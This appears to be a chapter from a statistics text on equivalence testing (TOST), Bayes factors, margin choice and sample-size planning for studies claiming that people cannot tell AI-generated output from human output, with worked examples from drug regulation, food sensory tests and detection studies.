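Regulators faced this problem decades ago with generic drugs, whose makers must show that their product delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original does. A common method was to declare two products equivalent if their difference was not significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this rule penalises precise studies.

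Suppose that experts consider any difference below 20 units harmless, and that a small study finds a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6. The difference is not significant, so the products count as equivalent under the old rule. If a second study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the products no longer count as equivalent, even though this study gives much better evidence that the difference is below 20.

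Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared this rule with two one-sided tests, a procedure now known as TOST. In TOST, researchers start by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter, rather than that there is none, and must show that the data contradict this assumption. Lakens adapted the method for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). The poetry study can illustrate the steps, with a margin of five percentage points chosen only for the example.

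1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the equivalence margin. Here they agree to ignore any true accuracy between 45% and 55%.
2. They test the assumption that true accuracy is 55% or more. The readers scored 51% with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the test statistic is (51 − 55) / 3.1 = −1.29, and p is 0.10.
3. They test the assumption that true accuracy is 45% or less. The statistic is (51 − 45) / 3.1 = 1.94, and p is 0.03.
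4. They conclude that accuracy is equivalent to chance only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The larger p-value is 0.10, so the poetry study does not show that readers' accuracy was within five points of chance. With a margin of ten points, the larger p-value would be 0.003, and the study would show that accuracy was within the margin. The result therefore means little without a good reason for the choice of margin.

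A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. For the poetry readers, the interval runs from 45.8% to 56.2%, which is too wide for a margin of five points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still no more than 5%, because the true value cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

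An equivalence test is used alongside the ordinary test, not in place of it, and together they have four possible outcomes. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that a difference can be real but negligible, which often happens in large studies. A difference can also be real and too large to ignore, or there can be no significant difference and good evidence that any difference is negligible. If neither test gives a significant result, the data are inconclusive. Researchers who run only the ordinary test cannot tell inconclusive data from good evidence of equivalence.

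### A test that passed, and how easily it could fail

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) is among the few papers that apply TOST to AI output. The BEAGLE system uses a language model to imitate beginners learning to program, including their mistakes and detours. The researchers showed 71 people, from beginners to professionals, 12 animated recordings each of code being written. Half the recordings came from real students and half from BEAGLE. The raters labelled 62.2% of the real recordings and 56.6% of the simulated ones as "real".

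They were right in 450 of 852 judgments, or 52.8%. Wang and colleagues give a p-value of 0.053 for the comparison with chance, which matches a one-sided test of whether raters beat 50%. They then applied TOST with a margin of ±0.3 for d′, and estimated d′ at 0.15 with a standard error of 0.087. The two tests are:

(0.15 + 0.3) / 0.087 = 5.17, with p below 0.001

(0.15 − 0.3) / 0.087 = −1.72, with p of about 0.04

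Wang and colleagues used unrounded figures and report test statistics of 5.13 and −1.78, with the larger of the two p-values at 0.038. Both tests succeed, so by this method the raters' ability to tell AI output from human output was equivalent to none.

The interval gives a fuller picture:

0.15 ± 1.645 × 0.087 = 0.007 to 0.293

The whole 90% interval lies inside the margin and above zero. This suggests that raters could probably tell the recordings apart very slightly, and that any such ability was smaller than the researchers had decided would matter. The evidence that they could tell them apart at all is weak, since the 95% interval, from −0.02 to 0.32, includes zero. Still, the abstract's phrase "statistically equivalent to chance" does not mean that people were guessing. For raters with no response bias, a d′ of 0.3 corresponds to about 56% accuracy on single items, or 58% in a forced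 choice. Whether that is negligible depends on the purpose of the test.

The result is also fragile. The standard error of 0.087 comes from treating all 852 judgments as independent, but they came from only 71 people. If some raters are better at the task than others, one person's answers will tend to be right or wrong together, and the 852 judgments will contain less information than 852 independent ones would.

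Suppose the correctness of any two answers by the same rater has a correlation of 0.05, which is low. With 12 judgments per rater, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, which raises it to about 0.108, and the 90% interval becomes −0.03 to 0.33. The upper end is now outside the margin and the larger p-value is about 0.08, so the study no longer shows equivalence. A correlation between 0.01 and 0.02 would be enough to change the conclusion.

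Wang and colleagues do not report this correlation, so we cannot tell from their paper whether the test should have passed. The poetry study gives a rough idea of plausible values. Its 50 readers' scores varied slightly more than they would have if the judgments were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.03, though an estimate from so few readers is very imprecise.

The paper also contains the error that its equivalence test was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues write that expertise "offered no advantage", because graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners. But beginners made up 7% of the raters, or about five people, so the comparison could have missed a large advantage.

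The table below applies the margin of ±0.3 to several results for comparison only, since the other researchers did not choose this margin. The last column shows whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The warned and unwarned writers are from *Can Humans Detect AI?*, in which judges compared their documents.

| Test | d′ | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Within ±0.3? |
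|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones and real speakers | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | No | Yes |
| Warned and unwarned writers | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| BEAGLE, judgments independent | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 | No | Yes |
| BEAGLE, correlation of 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.33 | No | No |
| AI and human poems | 0.05 | −0.21 to 0.31 | No | No |
| GPT-4 and people, Prolific workers | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 | Yes | No |

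The poetry study has the d′ closest to zero, but its interval is so wide that it fails. The clone experiment passes comfortably, with an upper limit of 0.20. It is also stronger evidence than BEAGLE because Lavan and colleagues calculated a separate d′ for each of their 50 listeners, so the interval already allows for differences between people. By this standard, it is the best evidence of the six that people cannot tell, even though the original p-value of 0.100 could not have shown this.

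### Bayesian tests

TOST can show that a difference is small, but not that it is exactly zero. A Bayes factor can provide evidence that it is exactly zero, by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The first is that raters were guessing, so their true accuracy is 50%. The second is that they were not guessing, and for this the researcher must specify in advance a prior, which states how likely each possible accuracy would be. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of guessing means that the observed score was six times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

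The choice of prior can decide the result. Suppose the alternative to guessing treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If all judgments are independent, the BEAGLE score of 450 out of 852 then gives a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of guessing. This alternative performs badly because it gives most of its weight to accuracies such as 20% or 90%, which nobody would expect from a good imitation. If the alternative allows only accuracies between 50% and 60%, the same data favour it over guessing by about 1.6 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

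The poetry result also depends on the prior. The Bayes factor in favour of guessing is about 13 with the broad prior and about 2 with the narrow one. A study that reports a large Bayes factor for guessing may have shown only that raters were not extremely good or extremely bad.

Bayes factors do have the advantage of an explicit middle category. Researchers can decide, for example, to conclude that people are guessing if the factor for guessing is above 6, to reject guessing if the factor against it is above 6, and otherwise to call the result ambiguous. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, a psychology study published in 2026, reports simulations in which there was a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The result was ambiguous in 62% of simulated experiments with 30 participants and 33% of those with 57. Fewer than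 1% wrongly supported the absence of an effect.

*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* shows that 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* varied widely in how strongly they supported no effect. The evidence was strong on average, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

A Bayes factor and TOST can disagree because a Bayes factor compares guessing with an alternative, while TOST tests whether any departure from chance is smaller than a set margin. In the comparison of warned and unwarned writers, the Bayes factor with the broad prior is about 25 against guessing, yet the result is equivalent to chance under TOST with a margin of ±0.3. The judges' choices were very probably not random, but the departure from chance was smaller than the margin. For the poems, the broad prior gives a Bayes factor of 13 for guessing, but TOST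 is inconclusive because the data do not rule out a difference just larger than the margin.

TOST addresses the more useful question for most claims about AI output. Human and AI output are rarely identical, so raters' true accuracy is unlikely to be exactly 50%. The important question for fraud or cheating is whether accuracy is so close to 50% that people's judgments are of little use.

In another Bayesian method, the researcher sets a region of practical equivalence, which works like the margin in TOST, and combines a prior with the data to calculate how probable each value of d′ is. A common rule is to accept equivalence if the central 95% of this probability lies inside the region.

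If the prior treats all values of d′ as equally likely, the BEAGLE data give about a 96% probability that d′ is between −0.3 and 0.3. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32, so the result is undecided under the common rule. Under TOST, which uses a 90% interval, it counts as equivalence. The two methods use nearly the same numbers here and differ only in how much certainty they require.

The prior can change this verdict as well. A researcher who was already fairly sure that people cannot tell might use a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval then narrows to between −0.03 and 0.28, and the same data show equivalence. A sceptic has good reason to object, because the conclusion rests partly on the researcher's earlier belief in it. Researchers using either Bayesian method should therefore report the result under several reasonable priors, including one a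 sceptic would accept. None of these priors will correct the standard error if the raters' judgments are correlated.

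## How small a difference counts as none?

The equivalence margin, the largest departure from chance that is small enough to ignore, depends on what people will do with their judgments, so statistics alone can't supply it. Accuracy of 55% is too low to justify accusing a student of cheating, but a platform that collects judgments from thousands of readers, each right 55% of the time, may be able to identify an automated account with near certainty.

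In 1954, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest", as Lakens recounts in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. This difference, called the margin, is hard to choose. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) note in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a very small margin leaves a test with little power, while a very large one makes a claim of equivalence meaningless. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always find one just wide enough to count their result as equivalence.

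### The same margin on different scales

Researchers can state a margin in d′, in accuracy, or as the gap between the percentage of human items and the percentage of AI items that raters label human. The table converts between these scales for raters with no response bias, whose accuracy on single items is Φ(d′/2).

| d′ | Accuracy, single items | Gap in items labelled human | Accuracy, forced choice |
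|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 4 points | 53% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 8 points | 56% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 12 points | 58% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20 points | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 38 points | 76% |

A margin of five percentage points is stricter in a forced choice, where it allows a d′ of up to 0.18, than on single items, where it allows up to 0.25.

Response bias complicates the conversion between d′ and accuracy. Raters with a d′ of 0.3 who call 84% of items human are right only 54% of the time. This puts them inside a five-point margin on accuracy, but unbiased raters with the same d′ would fall outside it. If people will act on their own labels, the margin should be in accuracy, because their bias will affect their decisions too. If someone else will collect the labels and can correct for the bias, the margin should be in d′.

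### Where a margin can come from

The easiest way to choose a cutoff is to follow convention. Psychologists often call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations medium-sized and sometimes treat 0.1 as trivial. Since d′ is also measured in standard deviations, a researcher could borrow either number. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, call such benchmarks the weakest possible justification and advise against them. Conventional sizes aren't based on what happens if raters can tell AI output from human output by that much.

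Some researchers prefer a margin based on the smallest effect that anyone would care about, and in some fields they can measure it. In a study of depression, researchers asked 1,039 patients when they felt an improvement and compared the answers with changes in their questionnaire scores. The smallest change that patients noticed could serve as the margin. Researchers studying AI-written coursework could similarly ask examiners how accurate a suspicion must be before they would act on it.

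When no such figure exists, Lakens, Scheel and Isager accept a margin based on the sample size that researchers can collect. For example, 100 observations give a simple test a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, so the margin could be 0.33. They acknowledge that this margin reflects resources, not theory. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters, the agency wants researchers to admit this rather than adopt whatever margin they can achieve. The stricter rule suits public claims about AI better, because people who read that listeners cannot tell AI voices from real ones would not guess that the margin was set by the study's budget.

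Drug regulators often set the largest acceptable difference as a share of a known effect. When an effective treatment already exists for a serious illness, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. This non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by less than a set margin. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit of the existing drug over placebo, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. M2 is the largest share of that benefit that doctors would accept losing.

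The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower 95% confidence limit was 2.1 points, and the FDA used this as M1. It decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase of that size in the death rate over streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

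Trials of heart drugs usually set M2 at half of M1, partly because, according to the FDA, a stricter margin would usually require an impossibly large trial. For antibiotics, which have much larger effects, researchers commonly choose a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points in the outcome itself. The FDA is more flexible about M2 than about M1 because M2 is a clinical judgment. It might accept a trial that ruled out losing more than 52% of the benefit when the plan was to rule out losing more than 50%.

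In comments on the FDA's draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective and probably often poorly understood. The European Medicines Agency objects that a fraction is not a clinical justification in itself. If a drug has a very large effect, losing half of it could still do great harm.

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study had a d′ of 1.30 when distinguishing real voices from AI voices built from settings. With a margin of half that, 0.65, a new voice could pass even if listeners identified it correctly 63% of the time. Passing would show that the new voice was much harder to detect than the old ones, but not that it was undetectable. The method is still useful for measuring progress. AI researchers can also apply it more reliably than drug researchers can, because they can include the older, detectable voices in the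 same experiment instead of assuming that a difference from earlier studies still holds.

Food companies face a closer parallel when they change an ingredient and hope that nobody will notice. In the triangle test, which ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021) sets out, each assessor tries three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out. Someone who is guessing will be right a third of the time. The margin is the largest acceptable share of discriminators, meaning people who can perceive the difference. If that share is p, and everyone else guesses, the expected share of correct answers is:

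p + (1 − p)/3

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2018) classes the share of people who can tell two products apart as small if it is below 25%, medium from 25% to 35%, and large above 35%. With a margin of 30%, about 53% of answers are expected to be right. At that margin, under the 2020 draft of ISO's standard, a company with 60 assessors can declare two products similar if no more than 25 of them are right, with at most a 5% risk of error. Guessing alone would produce about 20 right answers. With a margin of 10%, the limit falls to 17, and a panel of pure guessers would fail about three times in four. This is why ASTM calls for 572 assessors at a margin of 10% but only 66 at 30%, when the risks of missing a difference and of reporting a false one are both 5%.

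These percentages do not carry over to AI detection. According to ASTM's conversion table, 26% discriminators in a triangle test corresponds to a d′ of 1.5. Raters with that d′ would be right 86% of the time when choosing between a human output and an AI output, which is too accurate to count as being unable to tell them apart. The triangle test is much harder because assessors don't know what kind of difference to look for. The margin of 0.3 that Wang and colleagues used for BEAGLE, their simulation of student programmers, would correspond to about 1% discriminators.

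ISO's definition of "similar" is more useful to borrow. Two products are similar if people can use them interchangeably. ISO states that this does not mean "identical", which no test can prove. Whether AI output is interchangeable with human output depends on its purpose. A synthetic voice might be interchangeable with a real one for a single phone call but not for an audiobook with a hundred thousand listeners.

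### Many readers of the same text

Small advantages add up when many people judge the same text and someone counts their votes. Suppose each of *n* raters is right with probability 50% + *a*, whether the text is human or AI, and their errors are independent. On average, the number of right answers exceeds half by *an*. Chance variation in that number has a standard deviation of about √n/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 2*a*√n, so the majority is right with a probability of about:

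Φ(2*a*√n)

With 55% accuracy, *a* is 0.05. For 101 raters, 2*a*√n is about 1.0, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. For 1,001 raters, 2*a*√n is about 3.2, and the majority is right 99.9% of the time.

A researcher can use the same formula to set a margin. Suppose the goal is to show that a majority vote would be right no more than 60% of the time. With one voter, that voter's accuracy could be as high as 60%. With 101 voters, each voter's accuracy could be at most 51.3%, and with 1,001 voters, at most 50.4%. The allowed margin above chance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so no fixed margin is small enough for any number of voters.

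This calculation overstates how well crowds can tell AI text from human text, because readers' errors on the same text are not independent. A convincing personal anecdote in an AI text will mislead many readers at once, and a stiffly written human text will make many of them suspicious.

For example, suppose 75% of raters are right about each of six texts, but only 25% are right about each of four others. Average accuracy is 55%. A majority vote of 1,001 raters will almost always be right about the first six texts and wrong about the other four, so it will be right only about 60% of the time. Adding raters would make the majority's answers more consistent but not more accurate.

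A majority vote can even be less accurate than the average rater. If 85% of raters are right about four texts out of ten and 35% are right about the other six, average accuracy is again 55%, but the majority vote of a large group will be right only 40% of the time.

Real texts vary in this way. In *Interrupting the Chain*, readers were wrong more often than right about the truthful AI-written items, but not about the fake ones. If every truthful item were equally hard, the majority vote of a large group of readers would be wrong on almost all of them.

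For a more gradual version, suppose that each rater's impression of a text has a part that all raters share and a part that is their own, both following normal curves. Let ρ be the shared part's fraction of the total variation among texts from the same source. As the number of raters grows, the accuracy of the majority approaches:

Φ(d′ / (2√ρ))

If individual raters are right 55% of the time, their sensitivity to the difference, d′, is about 0.25. As more raters judge each text, the accuracy of their pooled judgment approaches a limit that depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. The limit is about 65% if ρ is 0.1 and about 59% if ρ is 0.3. A researcher who wants to make a claim about crowds therefore needs to estimate ρ by having many people judge each text.

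### One message and one account

A person receives a voice message, apparently from a relative, asking for $2,000. Suppose one such message in a hundred is forged, and the person can tell forged voices from real ones with 55% accuracy. If the voice sounds artificial, the probability of forgery rises from 1% to about 1.2%, and the expected loss from sending the money without checking is about $24. If it sounds real, the probability falls to about 0.8%, and the expected loss is about $16.

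The recipient could instead call the relative back. However the message sounds, they should call if they would pay less than $16 to avoid the trouble, and should not call if they would pay more than $24. Their impression of the voice affects the best decision only in the narrow range between. A margin of five percentage points is reasonable for this purpose, because an ability that small would almost never change what the recipient should do.

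An accuracy of 55% might still matter to a bank. If 10,000 of its customers each receive one forged message, about 500 more of them will be suspicious than if they had all been guessing. Each customer is only slightly better protected, but the bank's total losses could be noticeably lower. Because each customer hears a different message, their judgments can't be combined, and the benefit grows only in proportion to the number of customers.

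Thousands of people may read posts from the same social media account. Suppose readers label 45% of posts from a typical human account "AI" and 55% of posts from a typical AI account. If 2,000 readers each judge one post from an account, the percentage labeled "AI" will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the ten-point gap between typical accounts is about nine times that. If there were no other variation, a platform could separate human and AI accounts almost perfectly.

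But people write in different ways, and so do AI systems with different instructions. Suppose the true percentage varies between accounts with a standard deviation of ten points, among both humans and AIs. The ten-point gap is then one standard deviation, and the platform would classify about 69% of accounts correctly in an equal mix. Adding readers would hardly improve this. Collecting more posts from each account would average out differences between posts, but not lasting differences in style between accounts.

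The platform can calculate a margin from these numbers. If it considers a d′ of 0.3 between accounts harmless, it can accept a gap of up to three points, so single readers may be right at most 51.5% of the time. If accounts vary by only five points, the limit is about 50.8%. Both limits are much stricter than the recipient's 55%. A study that found accuracy within five points of chance could support a claim about the phone message but not about the account.

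Readers can also show each other evidence, which a vote count doesn't capture. Suppose one reader in a thousand can find proof that an account is automated, such as a fragment of its instructions in an old post, and everyone else guesses. Average accuracy is 50.05%, which falls within any margin a study could realistically test. Yet if 5,000 people read the account independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the proof is over 99%. This matters only if others can check the evidence, because a reader who correctly judges by style alone will be hard to distinguish from the many who make false accusations. Where checkable proof is possible, a study should look for the most successful raters instead of testing a margin on average accuracy.

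### Can researchers choose a margin to get the answer they want?

Course material from the Technical University of Denmark includes a triangle test in which 40 of 100 answers are correct. With a margin of 25% discriminators, the similarity test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the products count as similar. Lowering the margin to 20% raises the p-value to about 0.11, which is too high for them to count as similar. A sceptic could reasonably object that the result depends as much on the researcher's choice of margin as on the products.

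Preregistration answers part of this objection. Researchers publish the margin and their reasons for it before collecting data, so they cannot fit it to the result. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing margins afterwards, because it is difficult to show convincingly that the data did not influence them. The FDA likewise does not accept a claim of non-inferiority from a trial that failed to show superiority if the researchers set the margin after seeing the results. Researchers can still choose a generous margin at the start, but preregistration at least gives critics a written justification to examine.

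More radically, Koobs and Koning (2026) propose in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers report the smallest margin the data support instead of testing a fixed one. This margin is the upper end of a confidence interval for the size of the difference. For the 40 correct answers out of 100, it is about 22% discriminators. Readers can compare that number with whatever limit suits their purpose. In a plain-language account of the work, Koobs and Koning argue that if an application has no natural margin, neither experts nor conventions can create one.

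The idea of taking the margin from the data goes back to the 1970s, but most statisticians have treated it as informal. Campbell and Gustafson object that a test against such a margin is bound to succeed. Ng argues that an identical repeat of the study would meet the reported margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that these objections assume the aim is a yes-or-no verdict. They guarantee instead that if the researcher fixes the confidence level at 95% beforehand, the reported margin will exceed the true difference in at least 95% of studies. Anyone whose losses grow with the difference can use the margin to calculate their worst-case loss with the same confidence.

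The guarantee fails if the researcher compares several confidence levels and reports the most convenient one. Koobs and Koning offer a method based on e-values, a measure of evidence, that allows this choice, but it gives a wider margin at the usual 95% level.

Their argument is convincing for studies of AI output, because the same result may interest a phone user, a bank and a platform, who need different margins. But a researcher who wants to announce that people cannot tell still needs to preregister what would count as "no", because that claim is a yes-or-no verdict.

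Reporting the smallest supported margin also makes existing results easier to use. That margin is a d′ of about 0.20 for Lavan and colleagues' voice clones, or 54% accuracy for unbiased listeners judging single clips. It is 0.31, or 56%, for Tohar and colleagues' Hebrew poems, and 0.57, or 61%, for GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's first Prolific experiment. Only the clones fall within the phone user's limit of 55%, and none comes close to the platform's limit of 51.5%, or a d′ of about 0.08.

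## How many judgments, raters and texts are needed?

To show that raters' accuracy is within five percentage points of chance, a margin that would suit someone deciding whether to trust a voice message, a study needs about 860 independent judgments. A social media platform might need a margin of 1.5 points, which takes about 9,500. Both figures assume that every judgment comes from a new rater looking at a new text. Real studies use the same raters and texts many times, and a study with too few of either can't support the claim however many judgments it collects.

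### Judgments

When true accuracy is close to 50% and judgments are independent, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 50/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of judgments. The sample size for a TOST equivalence test follows from this standard error.

1. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed score, so the score must be at least that far inside both limits.
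2. If raters are guessing, the observed score falls within 1.282 standard errors of 50% in 80% of studies.
3. For 80% power, the margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, standard errors.

Writing the margin as δ percentage points and solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≈ 21,400 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. With 860 judgments and a margin of five points, the study passes only if raters score between about 47.8% and 52.2%.

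Raters are unlikely to be purely guessing, and even a slight ability to tell AI output from human output makes equivalence much harder to show. If their true accuracy is 52%, only three points below the upper limit of 55%, a study needs about 1,720 judgments for an 80% chance of success. With 860 judgments, which would be enough if raters were purely guessing, the chance falls to 54%. The table gives the number of independent judgments needed for 80% power.

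| Margin | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 51% | True accuracy 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 215 | 225 | 250 |
| ±5 points | 860 | 1,010 | 1,720 |
| ±3 points | 2,380 | 3,870 | 15,430 |
| ±2 points | 5,350 | 15,450 | not possible |
| ±1 point | 21,400 | not possible | not possible |

In the cells marked "not possible", true accuracy lies on or outside the margin, so a sound test should rarely find equivalence, whatever the sample size. A cautious researcher would plan for a true accuracy of 51% or 52%, because 50% is the assumption most favorable to finding equivalence.

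An equivalence test doesn't need many more judgments than an ordinary test for a difference of the same size. Detecting a true accuracy of 55% with 80% power takes about 780 judgments, and showing that accuracy is within five points of 50% takes about 860. Equivalence tests seem to need huge samples mainly because researchers tend to want small margins.

The number of judgments needed also depends on the task. For a margin of ±0.3 in d′, a study needs about 600 judgments of single texts but only about 300 forced choices. Each forced choice requires the rater to read two texts, so both designs require about 600 readings.

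An uneven mix of human and AI texts wastes judgments. If the mix is arbitrary, a study should give accuracy on human texts and accuracy on AI texts equal weight. With that weighting, the margin of five points requires 860 judgments if the mix is even, but about 2,400 if only a tenth of the judgments concern human texts.

### Raters

Most studies ask each rater for many judgments, because finding a new person costs more than showing another text to someone already taking part. As with BEAGLE, the simulation of student programmers, repeated answers from one rater can carry less information than independent ones. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the number of judgments needed:

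design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

Here *m* is the number of judgments per rater, and the correlation is between answers from the same rater. Near 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

The next table shows the requirements for a margin of five points, true accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.05.

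| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Total judgments | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 860 | 860 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,030 | 206 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,670 | 84 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 5,100 | 51 |

Going from 5 to 20 judgments per rater more than halves the number of raters needed. Going from 20 to 100 reduces the number by only another 33 and triples the total number of judgments. More judgments per rater cannot bring the number of raters below about 43. A study with eight raters, like some of those in Ramos's review, would therefore be too small for this margin however many texts each rater read.

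If no rater can tell human from AI output at all, everyone's true accuracy is 50% and the correlation is zero. Researchers can't assume this when planning a study, because it is close to what they are trying to show. They can estimate the correlation from a pilot study, or choose a cautious value and then report the correlation they find.

### Texts

Texts differ in how human they seem, and a study that uses only a few may get an unusual set. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about research on language in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Experimenters tested whether their results would hold for new people, but not whether they would hold for words other than the handful they had used. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) extended the argument to that field, where experiments often use a small set of faces or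 descriptions to support a conclusion about people in general.

Unlike variation between raters, variation between texts does not disappear when people cannot tell the sources apart. If a researcher randomly split one class's essays into two piles and labeled one "human" and the other "AI", no reader could do better than chance over many such essays. But if a stiff essay from the "human" pile appeared beside a lively one from the "AI" pile, nearly every reader would get that pair wrong. With only a few pairs, average accuracy could be well above or below 50% by luck, and adding readers would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on those particular pairs.

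Suppose accuracy varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 15 points. With unlimited raters, the only remaining error comes from the choice of texts, and its standard error is 15/√*k* points for *k* texts. Making the margin of five points equal to 2.93 of these standard errors gives:

*k* = (2.93 × 15 / 5)² ≈ 77

This means 77 texts for single-item tests, half from each source, or 77 separate pairs for forced choices. A margin of two points needs about 480 texts, and the platform's margin of 1.5 points needs about 860. These numbers rise with a realistic number of raters. If each text receives 20 judgments, the margin of five points needs about 116 texts, even if all raters are equally skilled.

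The figure of 15 points is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges compared 41 opinion pieces by writers who had or had not seen a warning about AI detection. Each piece appeared in roughly 100 comparisons. Judges chose the least human-seeming piece 29.8% of the time and the most human-seeming one 76.5% of the time. The published rates suggest a standard deviation of about 12 points between pieces. Because both pieces in a pair vary, the standard deviation between pairs is about 17 points, which would raise the minimum from 77 pairs to about 100.

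Ignoring variation between texts can produce false claims of equivalence. Suppose a study has ten texts and thousands of raters, and accuracy over all texts of this kind is 55%, exactly at the equivalence limit. The test should wrongly declare equivalence in 5% of such studies. But average accuracy on the ten texts will fall below 55% about half the time. With so many raters, an analysis that treats judgments as independent will declare equivalence in nearly all of those cases, so its real error rate is nearly 50%.

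In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) asked 69 professional translators to judge just three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author. The average results were inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators distinguished the AI stories from the human one, a statistically significant share. These results are evidence about how translators read these three stories, but weak evidence about other stories, because the only human text was one story by one author. If accuracy varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the choice of three stories alone gives average accuracy a standard error of about nine points, and adding translators would not reduce it.

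The same problem affects stronger studies. Lavan and colleagues' interval for d′ with voice clones allows for differences between listeners but not between the 80 recordings. If accuracy varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the smallest margin that the data support would rise from a d′ of 0.20 to about 0.27. That is equivalent to a rise from 54% to just over 55% in accuracy on single clips. The result would still be good evidence of a small difference, but it would no longer fall within the phone user's limit.

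### Planning for raters and texts together

If raters and texts both vary, their contributions to the error add up. For *R* raters, *T* texts and *n* judgments in total, the standard error of average accuracy is roughly:

√(*s*²(raters)/*R* + *s*²(texts)/*T* + *s*²(remaining)/*n*)

Here *s*² is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. The first two terms measure how much accuracy varies between raters and between texts, and the last measures the remaining chance variation in each answer. Extra judgments from the same people on the same texts reduce only the last term.

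The following examples assume a margin of five points, true accuracy of 50%, and standard deviations of 11 points between raters and 15 between texts. No rater judges the same text twice.

| Raters | Texts | Total judgments for 80% power | Judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | not possible | – |
| 200 | 100 | not possible | – |
| 100 | 200 | 3,950 | 40 |
| 200 | 200 | 1,840 | 9 |
| 400 | 400 | 1,050 | 2 or 3 |

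With 200 raters and 100 texts, the study would fall just short of 80% power even if every rater read every text, a total of 20,000 judgments. With 200 texts, the same raters could reach 80% power by reading only nine each. Spreading judgments over more texts is usually the cheapest way to improve a study, because AI texts cost almost nothing to generate. Human texts are harder to obtain, and collecting enough of them is likely to be the main expense.

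Several texts by one author provide less evidence than the same number by different authors. If a novelist's chapters all seem unusually human, testing ten instead of one adds little information about how human other authors' work seems. The same applies to AI texts that share a prompt.

### Prompts and models

Whether a study also needs to sample models and prompts depends on its claim. To show that people cannot tell GPT-4.5 with a particular persona prompt from a human, a researcher needs only that model and prompt, with enough conversations. A broader claim that people cannot tell language models from humans requires a sample of models and prompts, because it generalises to ones that raters never saw.

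Prompts can matter more than texts do. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, the persona prompt lowered undergraduates' accuracy against GPT-4.5 by 41 points. Even if accuracy varied between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of only 10 points, supporting a claim about the average prompt with a margin of five points would take about 35 prompts. If accuracy varied as much between models, a study of five models would give a 90% interval for average accuracy that extended more than nine points on each side, no matter how many people took part.

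Few studies could test 35 models, and the average over models would be an odd thing to estimate anyway. Researchers choose models because they are well known or easy to use, not at random, and the available models change every few months. Das's analysis of pictures showed that those from recent generators are much harder to spot than those from early ones, so a large sample of older generators would have been a poor guide to newer ones. It is more useful to report a separate result for each model and include its name and version in the claim.

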